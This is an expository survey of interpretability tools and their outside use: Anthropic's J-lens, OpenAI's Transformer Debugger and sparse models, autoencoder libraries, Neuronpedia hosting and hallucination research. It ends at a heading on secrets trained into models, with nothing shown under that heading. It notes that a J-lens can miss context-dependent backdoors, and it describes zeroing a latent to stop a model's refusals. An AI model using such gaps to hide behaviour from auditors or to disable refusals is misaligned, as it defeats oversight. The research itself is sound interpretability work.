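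The team compares these representations to the "global workspace", a neuroscience theory in which a small amount of information becomes available to many parts of the brain at once. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and researchers can use the lens without accepting the comparison.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge limits of the lens. Its basic form covers only concepts that fit in a single token, its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it captures the relevant representations only approximately. Unlike an NLA, it can't express how concepts relate. A reader who sees "reward" and "bias" in a list can't tell who is biased or what the model intends to do about it.

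Its great advantage is cost. The table compares it with one of Google's SAEs and Anthropic's largest documented open-model training run for an NLA.

| Tool | Work to build it | Work to read one activation |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 131,000 latents, one site in Gemma 2 9B | 8 billion tokens; about a day on eight TPUv3 chips once the activations are on disk | One pass through the SAE; the latents need labels |
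| NLA, one layer of Gemma 3 27B | Warm start, then 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs | About 500 generated tokens |
| J-lens, any layer | Averaging over 1,000 prompts; no training | One matrix multiplication and the unembedding |

Averaging over 1,000 prompts takes more computation than one might expect. With ordinary backpropagation, one backward pass gives the sensitivities for one number in the final activation. Qwen3-8B's final activation has 4,096 numbers, so 1,000 prompts would take about 4 million passes, though each pass covers every layer. An outside group can still manage this, and it doesn't have to collect labels or store activations.

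### What the average Jacobian picks out

Within three months of the J-lens release, two outside groups published theories of why it works. Both used the formula in the paper and open-weight or toy models, so they didn't need anything trained by Anthropic.

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) treat the J-lens as an approximation to the best linear prediction of the model's future final-layer activations. If activations follow a normal distribution, the average slope of a function equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line. For example, if $f(h) = h^3$ and $h$ is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average slope is $\mathbb{E}[3h^2] = 3$, and the best-fitting line also has slope $\mathbb{E}[h \cdot h^3]/\mathbb{E}[h^2] = 3$. If $h$ is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average slope is still 3 but the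 best-fitting line has slope 1. The J-lens is therefore less accurate when activations are far from normal or when the later layers are strongly nonlinear. Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink towards the final layers of Qwen3-8B, which helps explain why the J-lens produces noise at early layers.

They also found that a small share of token pairs accounts for most of the total sensitivity. They fitted a lens on 200 text samples and kept only the 20% of pairs with the strongest effects. This raised the recall of intermediate concepts from 18.7 to 22.1 on average across six tasks, while keeping only 1% lowered recall to 16.5. The 20% filter didn't help on multi-step reasoning. The improvement is modest and comes from one model in unfinished work, but the filter is easy enough for any J-lens user to try.

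Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the assumption of normality, because a few activations in language models are far larger than the rest. The group, from MIT and Cornell, instead asks which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$, the strength of its effect in the averaged matrix is the product of three quantities:

$$\lVert J v \rVert = \rho_c(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;a(v)$$

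Here $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer. $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ range from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later tokens and across contexts, respectively. An effect of size 10 averages to zero if it points one way in half of all contexts and the opposite way in the other half, while a constant effect of size 2 keeps its full size in the average.

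The group tested this on small transformers that had learned to track three hidden variables. They made the variables differ in persistence, how fast they changed, or how much their meaning depended on context, and the J-lens ranked them mostly in the predicted order. They haven't shown that the ranking holds in a full-sized language model. One of Anthropic's odder findings is that the representations in the J-lens make up at most about a tenth of the variation in activations. The formula accounts for this, since none of the three quantities depends on how much a direction varies.

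The theory also suggests that the J-lens is likely to miss concepts whose effects depend heavily on context. Such a concept could matter a great deal on one prompt and hardly appear in the lens, whereas the topic of a document should show up well because it affects many later tokens in a similar way. Some hidden behaviours might also depend on context, such as a backdoor that changes a model's responses only after a rare trigger, so an auditor shouldn't treat a J-lens reading with nothing suspicious in it as evidence that the model is safe.

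## OpenAI's debugger, autoencoders and sparse models

OpenAI tried to describe a model's internals in words three years before Anthropic released its NLAs. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of it. Then, using only the explanation, GPT-4 estimated the neuron's activity on each token of a text. The closer the estimates were to the real activity, the higher the explanation scored.

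OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2, with a viewer and code. Most scores were poor. Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting. High scores could also mislead. One neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that covered every "stop" scored well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) explains that the scoring mostly rewarded explanations for covering a neuron's activity and barely penalized them for being too broad.

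### A session with the Transformer Debugger

OpenAI's Superalignment team built automatic explanations into the Transformer Debugger, which it released in March 2024. A user picks a prompt and asks why the model predicted one next token rather than another. OpenAI's demonstration videos, listed on Ecosyste.ms, use sentences in which GPT-2 small has to predict who receives something. In a typical sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the user compares "Mary" with "John" as the next token.

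The model gives each token a score before it calculates probabilities, so the user wants to know what widened the gap between the two scores. Every neuron and attention head adds a list of numbers $w$ to the residual stream. If $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the weights that turn the final activation into the two scores, a component's direct contribution to the gap, ignoring normalisation, is

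$$w \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

If $w$ is (1, 2), $u_{\text{Mary}}$ is (0.5, 1) and $u_{\text{John}}$ is (0.5, −0.5), the contribution is 1 × 0 + 2 × 1.5 = 3, which multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 20. The user can rank components by their effect on the gap to decide which to examine first. For this task, the important components include "name mover" heads, which copy a name from earlier in the sentence.

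The user then reads the explanations of the top components and the passages that activate them most. Next, the user switches one component off, runs the prompt again and compares the results. If the gap shrinks, the component mattered on this prompt. Users can also investigate why an attention head attended to a particular token, which they couldn't do with Anthropic's circuit-tracing library when it came out a year later. None of this requires writing code. Jan Leike, then one of the team's leaders, calls the debugger "a quick and easy way to discover circuits manually" in InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases Transformer Debugger tool* (2024).

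*Activation Server*, the documentation for the debugger's backend, describes two switches that let users replace MLP neurons or attention heads with SAE latents. But the supplied software runs only GPT-2 models and their SAEs. A researcher who wanted to debug a Gemma or Llama model would have to write new code to run it and also produce new explanations and example passages.

The debugger also depended on OpenAI's paid service to score explanations. The 2023 method needed the probabilities that the scoring model assigned to the tokens in its prompt, and OpenAI had stopped providing these for the relevant models. The debugger's replacement method is slower, and for many requests it logs an error and returns zeros.

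OpenAI last changed the code on 4 June 2024, less than three months after the release, according to the Ecosyste.ms record from spring 2025. OpenAI hadn't formally archived the project, but nobody there seems to have been developing it. Leike and the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had left in May 2024. By December, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) were calling OpenAI's interpretability team "departed but not forgotten" in their university course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. That was an exaggeration, since Leo Gao and Dan Mossing, who had both worked on the debugger, went on to develop OpenAI's sparse models.

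### TopK autoencoders

In June 2024, OpenAI published a method for training much larger SAEs. Gao and colleagues used a rule from 2013 called TopK, which keeps the $k$ highest-scoring latents and sets the others to zero:

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})\big)$$

If $k$ is 2 and five latents score 3.1, 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 2.5, the SAE keeps only the 3.1 and the 2.5. Because this rule fixes the number of active latents, the loss needs no sparsity penalty and is just the squared error of the reconstruction. Developers can therefore set L0 directly instead of searching for a penalty strength that produces it.

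The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents. Suppose that number is two. If a token's scores are 3.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, the SAE keeps the 0.1 even though it hardly matters. If they are 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.7, it drops three latents that probably matter. Gao and colleagues suggest it would be better to fix only the average number of latents per token.

Large SAEs also tend to waste capacity on dead latents, which Gao and colleagues define as those that haven't activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. To prevent this, they initialized the encoder's weights to match the decoder's and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations.

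### How much GPT-4's autoencoder captures

The team trained many SAEs on GPT-4 to find out how the error depends on the number of latents $M$ and on $k$. The error here is the FVU, the squared error relative to always guessing the average activation. The fitted law is

$$L(M,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln M - 0.042\ln k \ln M} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

With 32 active latents, this simplifies to about

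$$L(M, 32) = 1.49\,M^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

The formula gives an error of 0.36 for a million latents and 0.30 for 16 million. Adding latents reduces only the first term, and halving that term takes about 70 times as many. The remaining 0.20 may come from noise or from structure that a sparse sum of directions can't represent. Larger language models also need larger SAEs to reach the same error.

To measure the practical loss, the team ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, which understates the loss because it compares the damage with the effect of setting the whole activation to zero. Doing that is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

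The larger SAEs did better on most of the team's other tests. In GPT-2 small, removing one latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of possible output tokens, while removing a single number from the residual stream affected about 60%. However, the team used passages of only 64 tokens, which it admits may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

OpenAI released its training code along with the GPT-2 small SAEs, but not the GPT-4 SAE's weights. A June 2026 copy of the project page, OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders*, still lists SAEs only for GPT-2 small. Outsiders can study the method on these, but they can't check the scaling results for GPT-4. Some of the released SAEs are large for such a small model. One on Neuronpedia's *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI* page has 131,072 latents, about 170 for each dimension of the activation.

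The training method may have been more useful to outsiders than the weights. Alibaba, for example, uses the TopK rule for all the SAEs in Qwen-Scope. The rule takes about one line of code, so developers can adopt it after reading the paper.

### Models with most of their weights set to zero

An SAE leaves part of the model unexplained because its reconstruction is never perfect. For its next release, OpenAI instead trained language models that are easier to understand from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes small models trained on Python code. After each training step, the team kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share of weights kept shrank during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few input and output connections, which made the model less likely to spread one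 concept over many neurons.

The team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. In one, the model has to predict whether `.add` or `+=` follows a variable name, which depends on whether the variable is a set or a string. For each task, the software searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. It froze as many nodes as possible at their average activation while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a sublayer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them form the circuit. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (an ordinary one, without weights forced to zero) that predicted Python code equally well.

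The simplest published circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and the team could draw all of them:

1. In the first layer, one MLP neuron detects opening quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quotation mark and ignore the text in between.
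3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the final token. A positive value favours a double quote and a negative value a single one.

The circuit's nodes do the task almost perfectly when the software freezes everything else, and removing them from the full model severely damages performance. The circuit also applies to many prompts, whereas an attribution graph covers only one.

The team's circuit for nested lists has a more informative test. The model must close each list with one bracket or two, and it appears to choose by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens. If so, it should make mistakes on long lists, because two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a surprising failure on new inputs is much better evidence of understanding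 than finding a tidy circuit.

That circuit was also harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the published account leaves out 59 smaller components with another 1,217. The team chose the three circuits it studied by hand because they looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each.

### The cost of sparsity and the bridges to ordinary models

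Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Increasing the model's size improves both, but the team had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team hopes to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. At the current ratio, a sparse equivalent would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The team doesn't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model.

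One possible way around this is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. The team trained sparse models alongside a four-layer dense model, with a small network called a bridge before each sublayer to translate activations from one model to the other. In one test, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quote. The team changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to the value for a single quote, translated the change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test with colons in Python code had a weaker effect.

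These results are preliminary and come from two handpicked signals, but the idea has a plausible safety use. A bridged model wouldn't have to explain everything, and the team suggests training one only on examples of a behaviour such as deception or refusal. A later post about the work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, likewise treats the need to train a new model as a drawback, but one worth accepting because it makes the circuits so clean.

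OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models* page describes code for running the released sparse models and a dashboard for browsing their circuits. OpenAI has not released the Python text the models were trained on.

### Testing individual weights

A circuit explains what some weights do on one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description can predict where a single weight matters across all kinds of text. They tested OpenAI's sparse code model, Pythia-70m (an ordinary small language model), and a matched pair of sparse and dense models from Drori (2026), *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

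Their software sets one weight to zero and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 candidate descriptions in the form of short Python functions, such as one that returns true for the words "import" and "from". To score a description, the software removes the weight everywhere except where the description applies:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{CE_\varnothing - CE_0}$$

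$CE_0$ is the model's normal loss, $CE_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $CE_f$ is the loss with the weight active only where the description applies. If these are 2.3400, 2.3404 and 2.3401, the description recovers 75% of the weight's effect. The software also checks that keeping the weight active only where the description doesn't apply recovers at most 25% of the effect. A description that covers more than half of all tokens fails automatically.

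| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, but the last column is the safest summary because it excludes descriptions that passed by luck. The most useful comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training text. The dense model has about 50 times as many nonzero weights, so each one tends to matter less and is harder to measure, which may explain some of the difference. But among weights with large effects, the sparse models still did far better.

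Changing the language model that writes the descriptions moved the results by up to about 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Most nonzero weights failed the strictest test even in OpenAI's model, partly because the short Python functions can't express ideas such as "this word refers to a person". A passing description also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

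The form of a description can greatly affect its score. For one weight in the quotation-mark circuit, a function given only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. When the function was also given up to eight previous tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

### Circuits that aren't what the model does

Drori had raised a more serious problem five months earlier, while working in Anthropic's Fellows programme. The pruning procedure could produce circuits that differ from what the full model does. Drori found this after training new sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirming OpenAI's main result. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three language tasks, with a less clear advantage on the third, and the circuits looked easy to interpret.

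In one test, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, which makes no sense in English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of these prompts right. Choosing between "he" and "she" took about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder, but a procedure that only uncovered existing computations shouldn't have succeeded at it so easily. Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes. One node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the original model.

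Drori also used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". A circuit could predict this by matching the pronoun to Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. Both rules work when the two people have different genders, as they always did in the prompts used for pruning. On prompts where both had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the 77 circuits that had passed the original test gave it a probability near zero, so they relied on a shortcut that the full model didn't.

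The results are a strong argument against judging circuits only by their size and accuracy, but they don't show that OpenAI's published circuits are wrong. Drori set removed nodes to zero, while OpenAI froze them at their averages. Drori thinks OpenAI's method may be more faithful, though it would have needed around 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. The nested-list circuit also predicted failures in the full model, a kind of check that many of Drori's circuits would have failed. But the claim that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller relies on automatic pruning, and someone would have to repeat the comparison with a more faithful method to find out how accurate the claim is.

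Drori released code for pruning and for training bridges, which OpenAI's code did not include, and reports that the new code trains models about three times as fast. Another user, asher577, has since posted *no_topk*, a two-layer sparse model trained on the same collection of stories. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites OpenAI's work but starts from existing models. Its accompanying files, *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints*, contain versions of GPT-2 and Qwen models with weight matrices replaced by products of two sparse factors, so researchers can look for circuits without training a language model from scratch.

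### Which releases outsiders kept using

The debugger attracted more attention than the sparse models. About 4,000 GitHub users had starred it by spring 2025. OpenAI's list on Hugging Face showed 712 downloads in April 2026 for the one sparse model posted there. Stars measure interest rather than use, however, and the sparse models have led to more research that tests OpenAI's claims. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim needed OpenAI's trained weights to study its circuits one weight at a time. Drori needed mainly the method, and then supplied the pair of dense and sparse models that made Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's comparison much more convincing.

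Development of the debugger probably stopped more because of the maintenance it needed than because it was restricted to GPT-2. Researchers still use GPT-2 to test new methods, and Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists an outside release from November 2026 alongside OpenAI's SAEs. A model's weights stay usable for years, but a program with a server, a browser interface and a connection to a paid service needs regular repairs. Parts of the debugger remain in use, however. Neuronpedia's *oai_attention-head* page offers the code that OpenAI wrote to explain attention heads, and users have applied it to a Gemma model, which the debugger never supported.

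## Libraries, hosting and how much the tools are used

To learn anything from released SAE weights, a researcher also needs the model, software that can interrupt it partway through its computation, and a way to find one promising latent among thousands. The developers rely on free software from a few small groups for most of this.

### Finding and testing a latent in Gemma 3

Neuronpedia is the easiest place to start checking whether the chat version of Gemma 3 4B has a latent that makes it refuse requests. It hosts more than 64 million latents for the ten Gemma 3 models, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). A researcher can search the labels for "refusal", or enter a prompt and see which latents respond most strongly. Each latent's page shows the passages that activate it most, the next tokens it promotes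 and how often it is active. None of this requires a GPU, but testing a candidate on hundreds of prompts is easier with a local copy of the model.

The model has about 4.3 billion parameters, which take up 8.6 GB at two bytes each. The SAE's size depends on its width. Its encoder and decoder each need one number for every combination of a latent and one of the 2,560 numbers in an activation. With 262,000 latents and four bytes per number, that comes to

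$$2 \times 262{,}144 \times 2{,}560 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 5.4 \text{ GB}$$

An SAE with 16,000 latents takes only 0.3 GB. The model and the wide SAE together need 14 GB, which barely fits in a free Google Colab session, and the researcher may have to store the SAE at half precision to leave room for activations. The same experiment on Gemma 3 27B needs about 65 GB, so it requires a data-centre GPU.

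The researcher can load the SAE with SAELens, a Python library for training and using SAEs. This takes one command containing the names of the release and the SAE, but the names are easy to get wrong. SAELens' *Usage Guide* gives `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res` as the release name for this suite, while Google DeepMind's model card gives `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post`. The card's example also requests layer 12, but the folder it describes covers only four of the model's 34 layers, not including layer 12. Google probably copied the example from the card for its smallest model, since the text also mentions that model by mistake. A beginner might not work this out, although an experienced user soon would.

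The SAE also needs activations as input. A hooking library lets the researcher attach a function to a chosen point in the model. Whenever the computation reaches that point, the function receives the activation and can record or replace it. TransformerLens and nnsight are two such libraries, and SAELens works with both.

By default, TransformerLens rewrites some of a model's weights into a form that is easier to analyse. This changes the activations, so an SAE trained on the original ones may give wrong results. The mistake is easy to miss because the SAE still returns a list of active latents. SAELens therefore recommends loading the model without this processing. For Gemma 3, researchers need version 3 of TransformerLens, which was still in beta in April 2026, four months after Google released the SAEs. nnsight is an alternative, but the guide's nnsight examples are for Gemma 2.

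The researcher can now run one set of prompts that the model refuses and another that it answers, and check whether the latent is active mainly on the first set. If it is, the next step is to set the latent to zero and see whether the refusals stop. An attached SAE normally replaces the activation with its imperfect reconstruction, which can change the model's answer by itself. To prevent this, SAELens has an option that adds the reconstruction error back. Switching off latent $j$, with strength $z_j$ and direction $d_j$, then changes the activation $h$ to

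$$h' = h - z_j d_j$$

and leaves everything else alone. In the earlier toy example, the activation was (2, 1, 0.3) and the SAE reconstructed it as (2, 1, 0). Switching off latent A gives (0, 1, 0.3) with the error term and (0, 1, 0) without it. In the second case, nobody could tell whether a change in the output came from latent A or from the missing 0.3. The guide's nnsight example for switching off latents has this problem, so anyone who copies it should add the error back.

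*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, discusses further checks. An edit that changes nothing should leave the output the same. The researcher should also try changes of the same size in other directions, because if a random one stops the refusals too, the effect isn't specific to the latent. As with the Texas and California swap, even a successful edit shows only that the latent can affect the answer, not that the model normally relies on it.

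### Who builds the software and who pays

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. It used data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team, Lin writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025). For a while it was a game whose players submitted more than 10,000 explanations of neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024, Lin dropped the game and began hosting models and SAEs for researchers.

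The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, gave Neuronpedia a year of funding at about that time. Neuronpedia now also lists Open Philanthropy, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic as supporters. Google, OpenAI and Alibaba aren't listed, although the list ends with "and others". Public donations seem to matter very little. In October 2025, the donation page for Decode, the organisation behind both Neuronpedia and SAELens, showed one donor, David Chanin, who also helps maintain SAELens.

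Chanin and Joseph Bloom maintain SAELens, according to its *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, and many volunteers contribute code. nnsight comes from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded project that gives researchers access to large open models. Neuronpedia uses nnsight to run several of its models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

The ARENA course teaches people to use these tools, and some of its students later build new ones. Zach Goldfine, who was working through the course in 2026, wrote software that helps AI coding agents replicate interpretability papers on other models. Lin and colleagues report that his first attempt was a draft replication of an Anthropic paper about emotion concepts, on six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

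The developers depend heavily on this small group. Google directs Gemma Scope 2 users to SAELens to load the weights and to Neuronpedia for the demo. Anthropic's public interfaces for circuit tracing, NLAs and the J-lens are all on Neuronpedia. Seven of the nine releases featured on Neuronpedia's home page come from Google DeepMind or from Anthropic and its Fellows programme.

Hosting a release can take a lot of work. For OpenAI's weight-sparse model, which was trained only on Python code, Neuronpedia's usual labelling method produced useless labels such as "snippets of code". The team wrote a new method for Python and had to simplify a public collection of Python programs, because the model hadn't learned many of the words in the comments and variable names. Labelling Gemma Scope 2 also took longer than planned. At the end of January 2026, Chanin and colleagues expected to finish in mid-February,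 two months after the release. Lin made Neuronpedia's own code open-source in March 2025, partly because the team didn't have enough engineers to build every new feature itself.

In return, Anthropic contributes money and staff time, and its Fellows wrote the circuit-tracing library. OpenAI supplied Neuronpedia's first data. Google's main contribution is the tools themselves, which other developers build on. The companies get a public interface without having to run one, and outside researchers can compare tools from several companies in one place. But this arrangement leaves much of the field dependent on a few people and on grants that have to be renewed. If Neuronpedia closed, someone else could host a copy, because its code and several terabytes of its data are public, but they would still have to pay for the GPUs.

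### What happens after a release

Trained weights need the least upkeep. The original Gemma Scope is still available for Gemma 2, and Neuronpedia updated its labels in November 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Software needs regular work because new models keep appearing. Michael Hanna has kept updating Anthropic's circuit-tracing library since its release. Hanna, Chanin and nnsight's Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman produced the January 2026 version, which can trace any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library once the user writes a short file that maps the model's parts. In April, Hanna and Zheng Zhao added support for transcoders from a team at Meta.

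Anthropic, by contrast, describes its J-lens code as a reference implementation, which it doesn't maintain or accept contributions to. This matters less because the licence allows anyone to develop the code further and fitting a lens takes few prompts. Anthropic reports that about 100 are enough for a usable lens, a tenth of the number it used itself. By July 2026, Neuronpedia offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest of them Llama 70B, and was asking outsiders to contribute more.

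Hosted services can disappear while people still want to use them. Goodfire trained SAEs on Llama 3.3 70B and offered access through an API. In February 2026, Goodfire added a note to *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that it had deprecated both the API and the demo. Neuronpedia had started hosting a Goodfire SAE for that model three months earlier, so researchers could still use it there.

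When a newer model replaces the one a suite covers, the suite still works, but only on the old model. Google has since released Gemma 4, and the SAEs for it on Neuronpedia come from Chanin. Chanin also trained SAEs for Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, so outsiders can evidently cover new models at a smaller scale. But someone who wants transcoders for every layer of a new 30-billion-parameter model will probably have to wait for a developer to train them.

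Neuronpedia has also begun to replace the hooking software it depends on. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents a library with the same 34 hook points for every model it supports, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model, it processes text over 40 times as fast as the standard Transformers library. It includes a calculator that finds the smallest GPU for a given model and set of hook points. Lin expects to maintain the library because Neuronpedia's own services run on it, which is a better guarantee of upkeep than most free research software has.

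While comparing the new library with older ones on more than 50 models, the team found several incorrect outputs in the older ones and helped fix them. Lin doesn't name the libraries or models affected. Because of these faults, some published experiments may contain errors that don't come from the SAEs or the researchers' reasoning. Researchers can reduce this risk by repeating an important result with a second library.

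### Counting use

There is no good overall count of how much people use the released tools. The available figures measure different things at different times.

| Measure | Figure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of Gemma Scope 2 | None: the landing page of Google DeepMind doesn't track them and contains no weights | Everything |
| GitHub interest in SAELens | About 1,000 stars and 196 forks in November 2025, on the page of Decode Research | People who install the library without visiting GitHub; whether those who starred it ever used it |
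| Requests to Neuronpedia's API | A record 100,000 in one day by June 2025, according to Lin | The number of people, and anyone who runs the tools locally |
| Attribution graphs made on Neuronpedia | Almost 5,000 in the first two weeks | Whether anyone learned something from them |
| Studies using or comparing an existing SAE | At least 64 of the 138 that Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed | Which suite each study used; work outside the survey |

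A few automated experiments could account for most of the API requests, even though the figure seems large. At Neuronpedia's later limit of 120 NLA requests an hour, 35 programs running all day would make about 100,000 requests. Download counts would have a similar problem if Google published them, because a temporary cloud session may download the same weights every time it starts. The number of latents on Neuronpedia is even less informative about use because it measures how much developers have uploaded.

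Citation counts also miss a lot of use. A survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues describes two studies that used Gemma Scope SAEs, one on classifying text and one on sentiment, but its reference list doesn't include the Gemma Scope paper. A count of that paper's citations would therefore miss the survey, even though it discusses the SAEs in detail. Citation counts can also overstate use, because many papers cite a tool as background without using it.

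The survey is the best available evidence about research use. It covers studies of SAEs in language processing up to 12 October 2026, and at least 46% of them used or compared an SAE that already existed. Released SAEs have become ordinary research tools. But the survey doesn't break this figure down by suite, and the figure includes SAEs from academic groups and independent researchers as well as the big developers. The survey also drew mainly on academic databases and conference proceedings, so it probably missed some alignment research published only as blog posts.

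Even a perfect count would be weak evidence of progress in alignment, because a large share of the work with these tools is about the tools themselves. The survey assigns each study one main topic. Of the 138 studies, 61 are mainly about how to design SAEs or how to study and describe their latents, and only 17 are mainly about safety or alignment. Methods research can help safety later, and some of the other studies have a secondary safety purpose.

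Researchers also choose tools partly for convenience. A suite that loads with one command and comes with labels will attract more users than a better one that takes a week to set up. Teaching also influences which tools researchers use. Once ARENA has moved its material to Gemma Scope 2, its students will learn on Google's SAEs, and many will probably keep using them for their first research projects, even if another method would suit the question better.

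## What outsiders have learned about models with the tools

Outside researchers have used released SAEs and transcoders to study why models make up answers, withhold information, become harmful after fine-tuning and reason badly. Researchers have also tried methods that need fewer resources on several of these problems, so readers can judge what the tools added.

### Made-up answers

One of the first discoveries made with Gemma Scope concerned hallucination, in which a model confidently states something it has no basis for. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found latents in Gemma that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. These latents affected whether the chat model refused to answer, even though the SAEs were trained on the base model, so chat training seems to have reused a mechanism the model already had. The latents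 also disrupted attention heads that normally carry facts about the named thing to the final token.

Later work went in two directions. *HalluSAE* (2026) links individual latents to kinds of error, such as replacing one number or one name with another. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used no SAEs and asked how a model decides whether to answer at all. They compared the scores that the model gives to possible first tokens of its reply:

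$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

Here $z_t(x)$ is the score of token $t$ after the question $x$. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains tokens that begin abstentions such as "Don't know", and $\mathcal{C}$ contains all the others. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a $\Delta$ of 3.25, which made the highest-scoring token in $\mathcal{C}$ about 26 times as likely as the highest-scoring one in $\mathcal{A}$. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, $\Delta$ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but for 27% of the unanswerable questions it was still positive, meaning that answering was more likely than abstaining by this measure.

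The team looked for the parts responsible by putting an adjustable gate on every attention head and MLP sublayer. It trained the gates to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on the rest, while adding pressure to open or close them all. The important parts, typically about 5% of the total, were those whose gates did not move with this pressure. Parts that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier trained on these parts' activations made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than $\Delta$ did, and also worked on models with 27 to 35 billion parameters.

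SAEs are still better for describing what a model is uncertain about, because attention heads aren't labeled with concepts. But the method based on attention heads takes fewer resources and has made more progress in getting models to say when they don't know. It also works on models such as Phi-4 and Ministral, which none of the big SAE suites cover.

### Secrets trained into a model

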